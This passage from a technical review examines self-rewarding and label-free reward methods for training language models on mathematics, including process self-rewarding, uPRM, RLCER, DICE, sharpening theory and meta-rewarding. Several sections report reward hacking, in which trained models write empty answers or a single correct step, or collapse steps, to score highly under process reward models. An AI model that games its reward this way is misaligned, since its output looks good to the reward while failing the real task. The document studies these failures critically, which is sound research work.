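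### How much the models gained

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-72B. M0 is the model before their training, M1 is the model after supervised fine-tuning, and M2, M3 and M4 are the models after one, two and three rounds of self-rewarding. For comparison, they also ran self-rewarding with Yuan and colleagues' prompt for scoring whole solutions. The table shows average accuracy across GSM8K, MATH, Gaokao2023En, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

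| Model and what it judged | M0 | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, steps | 36.1% | 51.3% | 53.8% | 54.2% | 55.7% |
| 7B, whole solutions | 36.1% | 51.9% | 50.2% | 51.1% | 53.1% |
| 72B, steps | 48.6% | 55.9% | 59.4% | 59.3% | 60.6% |
| 72B, whole solutions | 48.6% | 57.1% | 58.7% | 58.5% | 55.8% |

From M1 to M4, average scores improved much more with step judging than with whole-solution judging, but for the 72B model the difference depends heavily on a few problems. The average gives all six test sets equal weight, although two are small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and AMC 2023 has 40 (*AlphaOne*, 2025), so a single problem changes the score by 3.3 or 2.5 points. The 72B model that judged steps gained three problems on AIME and five on AMC, which account for about four fifths of the rise in its average. The 72B model that judged whole solutions got slightly worse, and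 three problems account for that decline.

Scores on these two sets also vary a lot by chance. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), results for various reasoning models typically have a spread of 3 to 7 points on AIME 2024 and 3 to 9 on AMC 2023, compared with about 1 point on a 500-problem sample of MATH. Zhang and colleagues took one greedy answer per problem, which removes the randomness of sampling, but chance differences between training runs can still change whether a model solves a few of the problems.

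Without AIME and AMC, the 7B model's average gain from M1 to M4 is about 2.6 points when it judges steps and 0.9 when it judges whole solutions. For the 72B model, the gains are about 1.3 and 0.2 points. Judging steps still gives the larger gain at both sizes, but by less than 2 points. The best evidence is the 7B model's accuracy on MATH, a much larger test than AIME or AMC, which rose from 69.5% to 73.3% with step judgments and from 69.0% to 70.2% with whole-solution scores.

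Even this doesn't show that judging steps instead of whole solutions made the difference. The two methods also differ in whether the model compares or scores, in the criteria it uses, and in the examples that taught it to judge. A run that compared whole solutions in pairs would have helped separate these causes.

Most of the 7B model's improvement came before any self-rewarding. Supervised fine-tuning raised its average from 36.1% to 51.3%, a gain more than three times that of the next three rounds combined. This stage used 28,889 worked solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection of mathematics problems. OpenAI's o1 had split the solutions into numbered steps.

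Training also led the model to write fewer, longer steps. On MATH, the 72B model's solutions went from an average of 8.4 steps to 5.5, while the average length of a step grew from 61 to 97. Multiplying these averages suggests that solutions stayed about the same length, so the model was putting more into each step. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign of better steps and add that it reflects the judge's preferences. A judge that compares single steps may well prefer the one that gets further through the problem, as in the pens example, where the winning candidate finishes it. If this continued, the model would end up comparing nearly whole solutions again.

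### The judge's outside teachers

Zhang and colleagues write that the models improved from M1 to M4 without additional guidance. This is fair for the three rounds, which used no known answers or outside labels, but the models' ability to judge came from outside.

To create examples of judging, Zhang and colleagues trained a process reward model (PRM), based on Qwen2.5-72B, on the human labels in PRM800K. They used it to score candidate steps during a tree search, and paired the highest-scoring step with the lowest-scoring one. They then had o1 compare the two steps twice, in opposite orders, and explain its verdict each time. They kept the 4,679 pairs for which both verdicts were the same and matched the PRM's ranking. They set aside 500 of these for testing and included the rest in the supervised fine-tuning data used to produce M1.

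| Accuracy on the 500 test pairs | M0 | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 57.2% | 92.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% | 92.2% |
| 72B | 73.4% | 95.6% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 95.6% |

Training on a few thousand examples took the 7B model from judging barely better than chance to being usually right. After that, its accuracy stayed flat. Zhang and colleagues describe a small dip followed by a recovery as the models got better at mathematics, but the 7B model's recovery amounts to three test pairs. So there is no good evidence that self-rewarding made the models better judges. The test is also probably easier than the real task, because it contains only pairs on which the PRM and o1 agreed. When the model compares six of its own candidates, many of the differences will be less clear.

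PRM800K also includes solutions to 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems, because Lightman and colleagues needed more training material and kept only 500 problems for testing. This overlap makes the MATH results a little less independent of the judge's training, although the labels could reach Zhang and colleagues' models only indirectly, through the PRM's choices.

### Process reward models without step labels

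Some earlier methods avoid human step labels by inferring the labels from known answers, for instance by completing a solution many times from each step and counting how often the final answer is right. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) train their reward model, uPRM, without step labels or known answers. They use the probabilities that a language model already assigns to the judgments "correct" and "incorrect".

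Their method puts a plus sign after each step it takes to be correct and a minus sign after the first step it takes to be wrong. A language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, reads the marked solution, which gives a probability for each sign. With $p_t^{+}$ and $p_t^{-}$ for the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step $t$, the score for a first error at step $j$ is

$$S(j) = \log p_j^{-} + \sum_{t<j}\log p_t^{+}$$

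If there is no error, the score is the sum of the log-probabilities of all the plus signs. Suppose the model gives a plus sign probabilities of 0.95, 0.3 and 0.6 after the three steps of a solution. The score is the logarithm of the product in the last column.

| First error | Calculation | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Step 2 | 0.95 × 0.7 | 0.67 |
| Step 3 | 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.4 | 0.11 |
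| None | 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.17 |

The most plausible reading is that step 2 contains an error. Gadetsky and colleagues combine about 13 marked solutions at a time, so the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. They then train uPRM, the same language model with a small set of added parameters, to propose the error positions with the highest joint score.

If every solution is marked as having its error at step 1, or none is marked as having an error, the language model picks up the pattern and the joint score becomes high whatever the solutions contain. Gadetsky and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty when more than roughly three quarters of the proposed positions are of these two kinds. They also reward uPRM for keeping its predictions spread out. With too little of this reward, uPRM quickly became almost certain of its predictions and reached the highest joint scores, which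 suggests that it was exploiting the score.

On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, uPRM had a higher F1 than the same language model scoring each solution separately. F1 here is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones.

| F1 on ProcessBench | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, one solution at a time | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
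| uPRM | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 |

It still detects errors poorly. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, it located the first error in only 34% of flawed solutions. Yet when it picked the best of eight solutions by a 7B model, accuracy averaged 60.1% across three test sets, compared with 60.0% to 60.8% for nine PRMs trained with step labels or known answers. Scores this close are little help in distinguishing a good PRM from a mediocre one.

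Gadetsky and colleagues also used uPRM as a reward to train three Qwen models by online reinforcement learning, with the reward close to the lowest score of any step. Averaged over three test sets, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 47.3% with uPRM alone and 43.2% with known answers, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 54.3% and 52.6%. When the only reward came from a PRM trained on human labels for the same solutions, the 7B model's training collapsed within 50 updates because the model learned to write empty or meaningless answers, which this PRM scored highly.

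uPRM did not prevent such exploitation entirely. After about 100 updates, a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B, began to write one correct opening step and stop, for which uPRM gave it scores of 0.94 to 0.99. Under a reward based on the lowest-scoring step, each further step is only another chance to lose points. When Gadetsky and colleagues trained another PRM on uPRM's labels, the policy instead put its entire solution into one long step. These are extreme versions of the trend towards fewer and longer steps in Zhang and colleagues' models. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the general point that a PRM is a learned judge, and so brings back the openness to gaming that exact checks of the final answer had removed.

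uPRM still has three outside influences. It has 14 billion parameters and stays fixed while it is used to train smaller models, so its reward is not strictly a self-reward. Its language model had already been instruction-tuned, though not on step labels. It was also trained on solutions from PRM800K, most of which Lightman and colleagues had selected because they were convincing but wrong. That selection relied on known answers and on a PRM trained with human labels, although uPRM was not trained on the labels.

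### Rubrics that the model writes for itself

*Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) still uses known answers but not labelled steps. In its method, RLCER, the policy solves a problem and also writes a rubric for judging the reasoning, which is a list of criteria with positive or negative points. The criteria apply to the whole chain of thought, so they describe its strengths and weaknesses without marking each step.

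One problem in the paper is to count the years after 2013 and before 10000 that consist of four consecutive digits in any order. The model answered 131 instead of 149. The answer lost four points on the rubric for failing to check edge cases and two for listing numbers by hand instead of using a formula.

A separate model checks which of the sampled solutions satisfy each criterion. A criterion is valid only if some solutions satisfy it and others don't, and if satisfying it correlates above 0.2 with reaching the known answer. The policy earns a reward for correct final answers and another, between 0 and 1, for reasoning that meets the valid criteria. When it writes rubrics, it earns a reward for the share of its criteria that are valid.

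The validity test is easy to pass. Training used eight solutions per problem. If four are right and four are wrong, and three of the right ones and two of the wrong ones satisfy a criterion, its correlation with correctness is 0.26 and it passes. Even a criterion unrelated to correctness, satisfied by a random four of the eight, would pass 24% of the time. Such noise matters less when training averages over many problems, but a valid criterion need not describe anything that makes the reasoning correct.

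The table compares RLCER with online reinforcement learning that uses known answers alone. Both methods start from the same fine-tuned models, and each score is an average over 16 answers per question.

| Accuracy | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, known answers | 29.4% | 30.2% | 79.5% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, RLCER | 29.4% | 30.6% | 81.9% | 44.9% |
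| Qwen3-8B, known answers | 34.8% | 32.5% | 84.5% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, RLCER | 37.5% | 33.3% | 86.4% | 48.8% |

The gains are small, averaging 0.9 points on the three mathematics sets for the 4B model and 1.8 for the 8B. They extend to GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, although training used only mathematics. The reward for writing valid criteria seems to matter. With it, the policy's rubrics became harder to satisfy and their correlation with correct answers rose, whereas without it they became easier to satisfy and the correlation stayed flat.

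Sheng and colleagues also trained the model on the rubric reward alone and report that accuracy rose "without any outcome reward". Random rewards brought no improvement, so the rubrics carried useful information. But even without the direct reward for a correct answer, RLCER still uses the known answers to decide which criteria are valid. It also relied on a stronger model, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking, to write the 40,000 examples that taught the policy to solve problems and write rubrics. Doubao's verdicts were also used to train the model that checks the criteria, whose parameters then stay frozen.

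## DICE: DPO's implicit reward used to label new data

A model trained with DPO can score any answer without an added judge, vote or rubric. This score, the implicit reward, is beta times the log of the ratio between the model's probability of the answer and the reference model's. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, used it to label new preference pairs and ran DPO again. Their method, DICE, raised the win rates of two chat models by 8 and 9 percentage points. They didn't test it on reasoning, and the evidence from mathematics is less encouraging.

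### Labelling answers with two copies of the model

Chen and colleagues started from two public models already trained with DPO, Zephyr 7B and a version of Llama-3 8B. Both had been trained on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs. Chen and colleagues call these human preferences, but UltraFeedback's published title includes the phrase "scaled AI feedback", so the original judgments probably came from other language models.

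One round of DICE has five steps:

1. The current model writes 16 answers to each prompt.
2. A program computes each answer's implicit reward from the current model and its predecessor. In the first round, the predecessor is the reference model from the original DPO training.
3. The program subtracts a penalty for length. The answer with the highest result becomes the chosen one and the answer with the lowest becomes the rejected one.
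4. It mixes in some of the original UltraFeedback pairs.
5. DPO on the mixture produces the next model, with the current model as the reference.

Labelling the new answers costs almost nothing, since it needs only the probabilities that two existing models assign to each one.

The implicit reward measures how much the latest DPO training changed an answer's probability, so a likely answer can score badly. In this invented example, a teacher again needs two pens for each of 30 pupils and buys them in packs of 12. Beta is 0.1 and the penalty is 0.001 per character.

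| Answer | Log-probability now | Log-probability before | Implicit reward | Characters | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "6 packs." | −8 | −7 | −0.1 | 8 | −0.11 |
| "30 × 2 = 60 and 60 ÷ 12 = 5, so 5 packs." | −14 | −18 | 0.4 | 40 | 0.36 |
| A long explanation that also reaches 5 | −190 | −197 | 0.7 | 600 | 0.10 |

The first answer is by far the most probable, but it becomes the rejected answer because DPO has made it less likely. The length penalty makes the short solution the chosen answer instead of the long explanation.

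### Correcting for length

With $|y|$ for the number of characters in an answer, the corrected reward is

$$r_{\mathrm{LR}}(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \alpha\,|y|$$

In Zephyr's first round, the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones when alpha was zero. Chen and colleagues searched for the alpha that brought this difference closest to zero. At the value they found, 0.023, the chosen answers were on average 21 characters shorter than the rejected ones. The search needs no preference labels because it uses only the lengths of the answers in each pair.

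Chen and colleagues suggest that the length bias comes from annotators who prefer long answers. But their plot of UltraFeedback shows almost no length difference between chosen and rejected answers. The bias may partly arise because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so a small positive amount per token adds up in a long answer.

The length penalty accounts for most of DICE's benefit. On AlpacaEval 2, one round with self-labelled pairs but no penalty raised Zephyr's length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers, from 12.7% to only 13.3%. With the penalty, the same round raised it to 18.9%. Doubling the penalty shortened the average answer from 2,109 characters to 876, and the win rate dropped to 14.4%.

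### Results on chat prompts

The table gives length-controlled win rates. Arena-Hard consists of 500 technical queries, and here a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters judged the answers.

| Training | Zephyr, AlpacaEval 2 | Zephyr, Arena-Hard | Llama-3, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.7% | 10.2% | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| More DPO on the original pairs, two rounds | 5.0% | 1.9% | 21.0% | 24.0% |
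| Prompted self-judging, two rounds | 14.1% | 13.5% | 21.8% | 28.0% |
| DICE, one round | 19.0% | 18.2% | 25.1% | 33.5% |
| DICE, two rounds | 20.7% | 18.5% | 27.6% | 39.1% |
| DICE, three rounds | 14.0% | – | 20.6% | – |

Two rounds of DICE added 8.02 points for Zephyr and 9.35 for Llama-3 on AlpacaEval 2. A third round reversed most of this gain. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round caused the drop. The source of the reward may also matter, because the implicit reward in the third round reflects what the model learned in the second. The model had labelled half of the second round's pairs for Zephyr and nine tenths for Llama-3.

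Mixing in the original pairs helped Zephyr more than Llama-3. Zephyr did best when half the pairs came from UltraFeedback, reaching 20.7% compared with 18.9% for self-labelled pairs alone. For Llama-3 the best share was a tenth, which raised the score only from 26.9% to 27.6%. Chen and colleagues chose these shares by their scores on AlpacaEval 2, so the headline gains are slightly inflated. The same shares also did best on Arena-Hard, though for Llama-3 self-labelled pairs alone tied for first.

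The prompted self-judge used the five-point marking scheme from *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. Chen and colleagues think its whole-number scores were too coarse to separate good answers, whereas the implicit reward can reflect small differences. The comparison was somewhat tilted toward DICE, because the self-judge had no training on judging examples, which had helped a lot in the original method, and DICE had an extra setting to tune. Still, DICE beat the self-judge on both models even without the original pairs.

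Chen and colleagues also checked the labels on 500 pairs of Zephyr's answers against GPT-4o's preferences. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of pairs. A conventional reward model trained on the same UltraFeedback data agreed on 62.4%, and one trained on 555,000 pairs from various sources agreed on 65.6%.

All of these results measure chat quality as other language models judge it. Even Arena-Hard, which includes technical queries, does not check whether final answers are correct.

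### Implicit rewards in mathematics

In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) also tested implicit rewards on mathematics, but they used problems with known answers. Llama-3.1 8B Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems. The researchers paired correct solutions with wrong ones and trained the same model on the pairs with DPO. They then used its implicit reward to choose the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each of 500 problems sampled from MATH.

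The table shows accuracy averaged over the three sample sizes and over three models that wrote the solutions: Mistral 7B, Llama-3.1 8B and Llama-3.1 70B.

| How the solution is chosen | Known answers in the scorer's training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A single solution, with no selection | – | 39.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct's own probabilities | None added | 45.8% |
| Math-Shepherd, a PRM with automatic step labels | Yes | 47.8% |
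| Implicit reward after DPO | Yes | 50.4% |

The second row is the closest to a pure self-reward, because it uses the model's probabilities without any training on the labelled solutions. When Llama-3.1 8B chose among 64 of its own solutions this way, its accuracy rose from 44.6% to 52.2%. Using its implicit reward after DPO with known answers raised accuracy to 57.0%.

Like a PRM, the implicit reward can also score an unfinished solution. Write $y_{\le t}$ for the solution up to step $t$ and $r(x,y)$ for the implicit reward of a complete solution. Then

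$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\le t}\mid x)} = \beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{\le t})}\Big[e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\Big]$$

The right-hand side is a kind of average of the final reward over all the ways the reference model might finish the solution, with extra weight on high rewards. The two sides match because $e^{r/\beta}$ is the probability ratio for the complete solution, which is the product of the ratio for the part already written and the ratio for the remainder. The second ratio averages to exactly 1 over the reference model's continuations, because the policy's probabilities sum to 1. The reward for a single step is the change in this quantity from one step to the next.

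The identity holds for any policy and reference model, however poor, provided the reference model can produce everything the policy can. It therefore doesn't guarantee that the score reflects correct reasoning. In Yuan, Li and colleagues' experiments, the known answers connect the score to correctness. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes implicit PRMs in general as replacing step labels with weaker signals such as final outcomes, self-evaluation or consistency.

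DICE needs a single model to be both a good scorer and a good policy, but one result suggests that these goals may conflict. Llama-3.1 8B Instruct solved 45.2% of the test problems before DPO. After DPO, the best scorer solved only 25.8%. Training with KTO, a different preference loss, raised accuracy slightly to 46.6% but produced the worst scorer of the group. Neither paper runs the full DICE loop on mathematics without known answers, so it is unclear whether the loop would improve reasoning.

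### Where new information could come from

In DICE's first round, the labels come from the difference between the DPO-trained model, $\pi_0$, and its reference model. Suppose that the new preference labels followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with the implicit reward as the underlying reward and no length penalty. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy, with the same beta as before, gives

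$$\pi_1(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

This idealised round repeats the change DPO just made. If DPO doubled the odds of one answer relative to another, the new round would double them again. Actual DICE labels keep only the order of the scores, so the size of the change can differ. But its direction still comes from the original preferences, which the implicit reward extends to answers nobody has compared.

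A method without outside preferences has to rely on what the model already contains. According to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data cannot add information about anything outside the data. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) start from this theorem in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* and argue that self-training can still help, because a model may hold "hidden knowledge" that ordinary sampling rarely brings out. It is easy to compute the probability of a given answer but can be extremely hard to find the most probable answer among all possible texts, and training can do some of this search in advance.

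### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues call this process sharpening, meaning that training moves probability towards answers that already have a high self-reward. For most of their theory, the self-reward is the starting model's own log-probability, $r(x,y)=\log\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)$. With the starting model also serving as the reference, the best policy is

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)\Big)=\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

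When beta is 1, training squares every probability and rescales the squares so that they sum to one. For example, suppose the model gives three possible answers to a problem with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives the second row of the table.

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
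| Beta = 1 (squared) | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Beta = 0.5 (cubed) | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Beta = 0.1 (11th power) | 0.996 | 0.004 | below 0.001 |

Squaring raises accuracy from 50% to 66% if the first answer is right, but lowers it from 30% to 24% if the second is right. Sharpening never changes the order of the answers, so repeating it can't make the second answer the most likely. With beta at 1 and each round using the newest model's log-probabilities, the first answer's probability reaches 87% after two rounds and 98% after three.

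Squaring the probabilities favours the most likely complete text, including its chain of thought, and in mathematics that text may not contain the most likely answer. Suppose three differently worded solutions, each with probability 0.2, reach the right answer, while a single solution with probability 0.4 reaches a wrong one. The right answer has 60% of the probability and would usually win a majority vote. Squaring reduces its share to 0.12 out of 0.28, or 43%, because the wrong solution is the most likely single text.

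Huang, Block and colleagues tested how often a model's most probable answer is a good one. They sampled up to 50 answers per question, kept the one with the highest log-probability, and compared the results with greedy decoding on grade-school and competition mathematics, logic, and multiple-choice science. Every model improved on at least one task, and at least one model improved on each task, but some models did not improve on some tasks. In most cases, accuracy stopped rising after 10 or 20 samples. Choosing by majority vote, or by log-probability divided by length, generally gave larger gains.

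More samples sometimes made results worse. With Llama 3.2 3B, the starting model was too weak on some tasks for its probabilities to be useful. With GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, the highest-scoring answers were short ones that left out useful reasoning. Each additional token lowers a text's total log-probability, so this reward tends to favor short answers, whereas the implicit reward in DICE favored long ones.

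Huang, Block and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on their own most likely answers, using model and task pairs for which selection had looked promising. Compared with greedy decoding before training, Phi-3.5 Mini's accuracy rose by a relative 19% on MATH, 12% on a logic task and 2% on GSM8K. Mistral 7B's rose by 9% on MATH, with large variation between runs. These figures come from the best copy saved during each run, so they are probably higher than someone without labelled problems could expect. They show that training can capture some of the benefit of sampling many answers, but the training was fine-tuning rather than DPO.

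### What the theorems guarantee

The theory asks how many samples a method needs before the trained model almost always gives the starting model's most likely answer. Huang, Block and colleagues' result for DPO rests on three main assumptions:

- **Coverage.** The starting model must already give its most likely answer a reasonable probability. The measure is the average over prompts of one divided by that probability.
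- **Margin.** On every prompt, the most likely answer must be more probable than any other by at least a fixed factor, $1+\gamma$.
- **Realizability.** The ideal sharpened model must be among those that training can reach.

The DPO version also needs an upper limit on a broader measure of coverage, $C$, that applies to every model training might produce. Under these conditions, with a small enough beta, the trained model gives the favoured answer a probability of at least $1-\delta$ on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of samples it needs grows as

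$$\frac{C}{\gamma^{2}\,\delta^{2}\,\epsilon^{2}}$$

Fine-tuning on the most likely of many samples needs no margin. However, a matching lower bound shows that any method limited to sampling answers and observing their probabilities needs a number of samples proportional to coverage in the worst case. Active exploration can avoid this dependence on coverage for some classes of model.

The version of DPO in the theorem trains the difference between two log-ratios to equal the difference between two self-rewards. It therefore uses the size of the gap between the self-rewards, while standard DPO uses only which answer was preferred.

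Coverage is a strong assumption for long chains of thought. If every token in the most likely 200-token solution has a probability of 0.9, the whole solution has a probability of about one in 1.4 billion. Huang, Block and colleagues give a weaker version of the theorem for answers that are nearly the most likely, and they point out that models usually produce a correct answer at least once in 50 attempts. But reaching a correct final answer by any route is much easier than producing one particular text.

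Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, extend the analysis to repeated rounds, with the current model's log-probability as the reward each time. They count a prompt as a failure if the final model gives its own most likely answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. With $n$ pairs per round and $T$ rounds, the failure rate is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\;\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}\right)$$

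Here $\kappa_0$ is the starting model's coverage measure, and $\gamma$ is now the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the next, over all prompts and rounds. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that any model in the run assigns to its own most likely answer on any prompt. Like the earlier analysis, this one assumes that training can reach the ideal model. It also assumes that $c$ and $\gamma$ stay above zero.

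Fu and colleagues emphasise that the second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds and conclude that iteration overcomes a poor starting model, but the bound supports this only weakly. Because $c$ covers the starting model too, $\sqrt{\kappa_0}$ is at most $1/\sqrt{c}$. The second term is therefore no larger than the first even after a single round, and further rounds can reduce the bound by at most half. A poor starting model also makes $c$ small, which raises the first term permanently.

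Even a perfect bound of this kind would measure confidence, not correctness: a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a failure rate of zero. To conclude from these theorems that a model will improve at mathematics, one must also assume that its most likely solution is usually right, which only experiments can check.

### Log-probabilities and prompted judges are different rewards

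Fu and colleagues cite the results of *Self-Rewarding Language Models* as consistent with their theory, but that method's reward was a written score out of 5. When a model judges its own answer, it reads the answer under a new prompt and may write out reasoning before giving a verdict. That verdict can contradict the probability the model assigned to the answer when writing it.

In the earlier example, the three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If a judge gives the second a reward of 1 and the others 0, the best policy with beta at 1 gives them probabilities of 0.33, 0.54 and 0.13. The second answer is now more likely than the first, a reversal that a log-probability reward could never produce. Training has corrected the model's most likely answer if the judge is right, but may have replaced a correct answer with an error if the judge is wrong.

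Huang, Block and colleagues note that a prompted judge fits their general definition of sharpening if its output serves as the self-reward. But their guarantees for particular algorithms assume log-probabilities, and they didn't experiment with prompted judges. Both papers compute the reward directly from the model's probabilities. A prompted judge's scores can vary between attempts, and its standards can change when training updates the model.

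## A judge that changes with the model, compared with a frozen judge

When the model being trained is also the judge, every DPO update can change how it judges. Developers can avoid this by using a frozen judge, such as a copy of the starting model that keeps labelling answers while the model trains. In a direct comparison on a safety task, the changing judge did slightly better when its labels were fairly reliable from the start. When the labels were less reliable, the changing judge's errors built up from round to round, while most of the damage with the frozen judge occurred in the first round.

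### Keeping up with the policy

A frozen judge may become less accurate as the policy's answers move away from those it can assess well, as *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues for reward models. The paper's method, SAVE, keeps updating a separate reward network on the policy's latest answers, without new human labels. The network also learns to predict the average score for each prompt. Answers that score clearly above this average become positive examples, those clearly below it become negative ones, and training skips the rest.

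With Qwen3-4B as the policy, SAVE raised the reward network's average accuracy on six tests of reward models from 76.0% to 77.3%. More training on old preference data raised it to only 76.4%. When Wang and colleagues stopped updating the policy, accuracy reached 76.5%, so part of the gain came from training on a changing policy's answers. A chat model trained with the improved reward network scored 33.9% on Arena-Hard, compared with 30.2% for one trained with the original network.

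But updating a judge on its own scores can also fail. Training the network to separate its highest-scoring answer from its lowest gave 76.1% accuracy, almost no gain. Replacing the learned average with the plain mean of the sampled scores lowered accuracy to 68.6%.

SAVE trains its judge deliberately, whereas a self-judge usually changes as a side effect of training on answers. There is little evidence that this side effect improves its judging. Agreement with human rankings rose by 3 points in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, and accuracy at comparing reasoning steps stayed about the same in Process-based Self-Rewarding.

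### How an error reaches the next round

A self-judge has the same parameters as the policy, so an update that teaches the policy a mistake can also make the judge more likely to accept that mistake in the next round.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, describe this with two gradients. Write $g_A$ for the gradient of the loss on answers, and $g_J$ for the gradient of a loss that measures how badly the judge's verdicts match an outside standard. A small training step of size $\eta$ against $g_A$ changes the judge's loss by approximately

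$$-\,\eta\,\langle g_J,\, g_A\rangle$$

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the product is positive, and training on answers improves the judge too. Wrong labels change $g_A$ and can make the product negative. The same training step then makes the judge worse, and that judge labels the next round. With a frozen judge, wrong labels can still harm the policy but not the judge. The calculation covers one small step, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove collapse over many rounds.

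### Training the model to judge its own judgments

One repair is to train the judge as well as the policy. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gave the model a third role, meta-judge, in which it compares its own judgments. On AlpacaEval's maths prompts, the trained model was only slightly better than the Llama-3 8B Instruct model it started from. Training reused the general prompts from the original self-rewarding experiments.

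One round has five steps:

1. The current model writes seven answers to each prompt and scores each answer 11 times under the original five-point scheme.
2. A program averages the scores and forms a pair of answers. To discourage long answers, it chooses the shortest of those near the top score and rejects the longest of those near the bottom.
3. The program also picks the answer whose 11 scores vary most. The model compares the judgments of that answer two at a time, in both orders.
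4. From these comparisons, the program computes a rating for each judgment, much as chess ratings come from the results of games. The highest- and lowest-rated judgments form a second pair.
5. DPO trains the model on both kinds of pair.

After four rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. The same loop without the meta-judge reached 35.5%. On Arena-Hard, the scores were 29.1% with the meta-judge and 27.3% without it, a difference within the margin of error.

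The evidence that the judge improved is weaker. In one test, each model ranked seven answers from the starting model, and GPT-4 then compared the top and bottom ones. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the meta-judged model 72.3% of the time after two rounds, compared with 60.0% for the model without a meta-judge. After four rounds the gap had nearly closed, at 79.3% and 78.4%. On a fixed set of 170 pairs, the models agreed with GPT-4 57.4% and 53.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

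The meta-judge also developed biases. When two judgments gave different scores, it favoured the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Training on these preferences raised the judge's average score from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, which left less room to separate good answers from better ones. When two judgments gave the same score, the share of comparisons in which the meta-judge chose the one shown first rose from 48% to 88%. Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in the first two rounds and report that this position bias limited further improvement. The meta-judge had the same problem as the judge it was meant to improve, because nothing outside the model checked it.

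### Using agreement to decide how far to trust a label

Another repair, *CREAM* (2024), uses successive models as judges and compares how they rank the same answers. The more the rankings agree, the more weight DPO gives to the preference labels. DPO also trains on the same pairs with the chosen and rejected answers swapped, and gives these swapped pairs more weight when agreement is low.

The table shows results for Llama-3 after two rounds. CREAM and the version in the third column score answers with DPO's implicit reward.

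| Accuracy | Before self-rewarding | Plain loop, implicit reward | Plain loop, prompted judge | CREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.39% | 77.48% | 78.99% | 81.73% |
| ARC-Challenge | 80.14% | 81.23% | 76.28% | 83.36% |

CREAM did best on both tests, and its gain of 3.3 points on GSM8K is one of the few signs that repairing a general self-rewarding loop can help with mathematics. To see how the swapped pairs work, suppose the original label has a weight of 0.8 and the swapped one 0.2. With $m$ for the margin between the implicit rewards, the loss is

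$$-0.8\log\sigma(m)\;-\;0.2\log\sigma(-m)$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(m)=0.8$. Ordinary DPO keeps pushing the two answers apart, but this loss stops once the model gives the label a probability of 80%. With equal weights, the best margin is zero and the pair teaches the model no preference.

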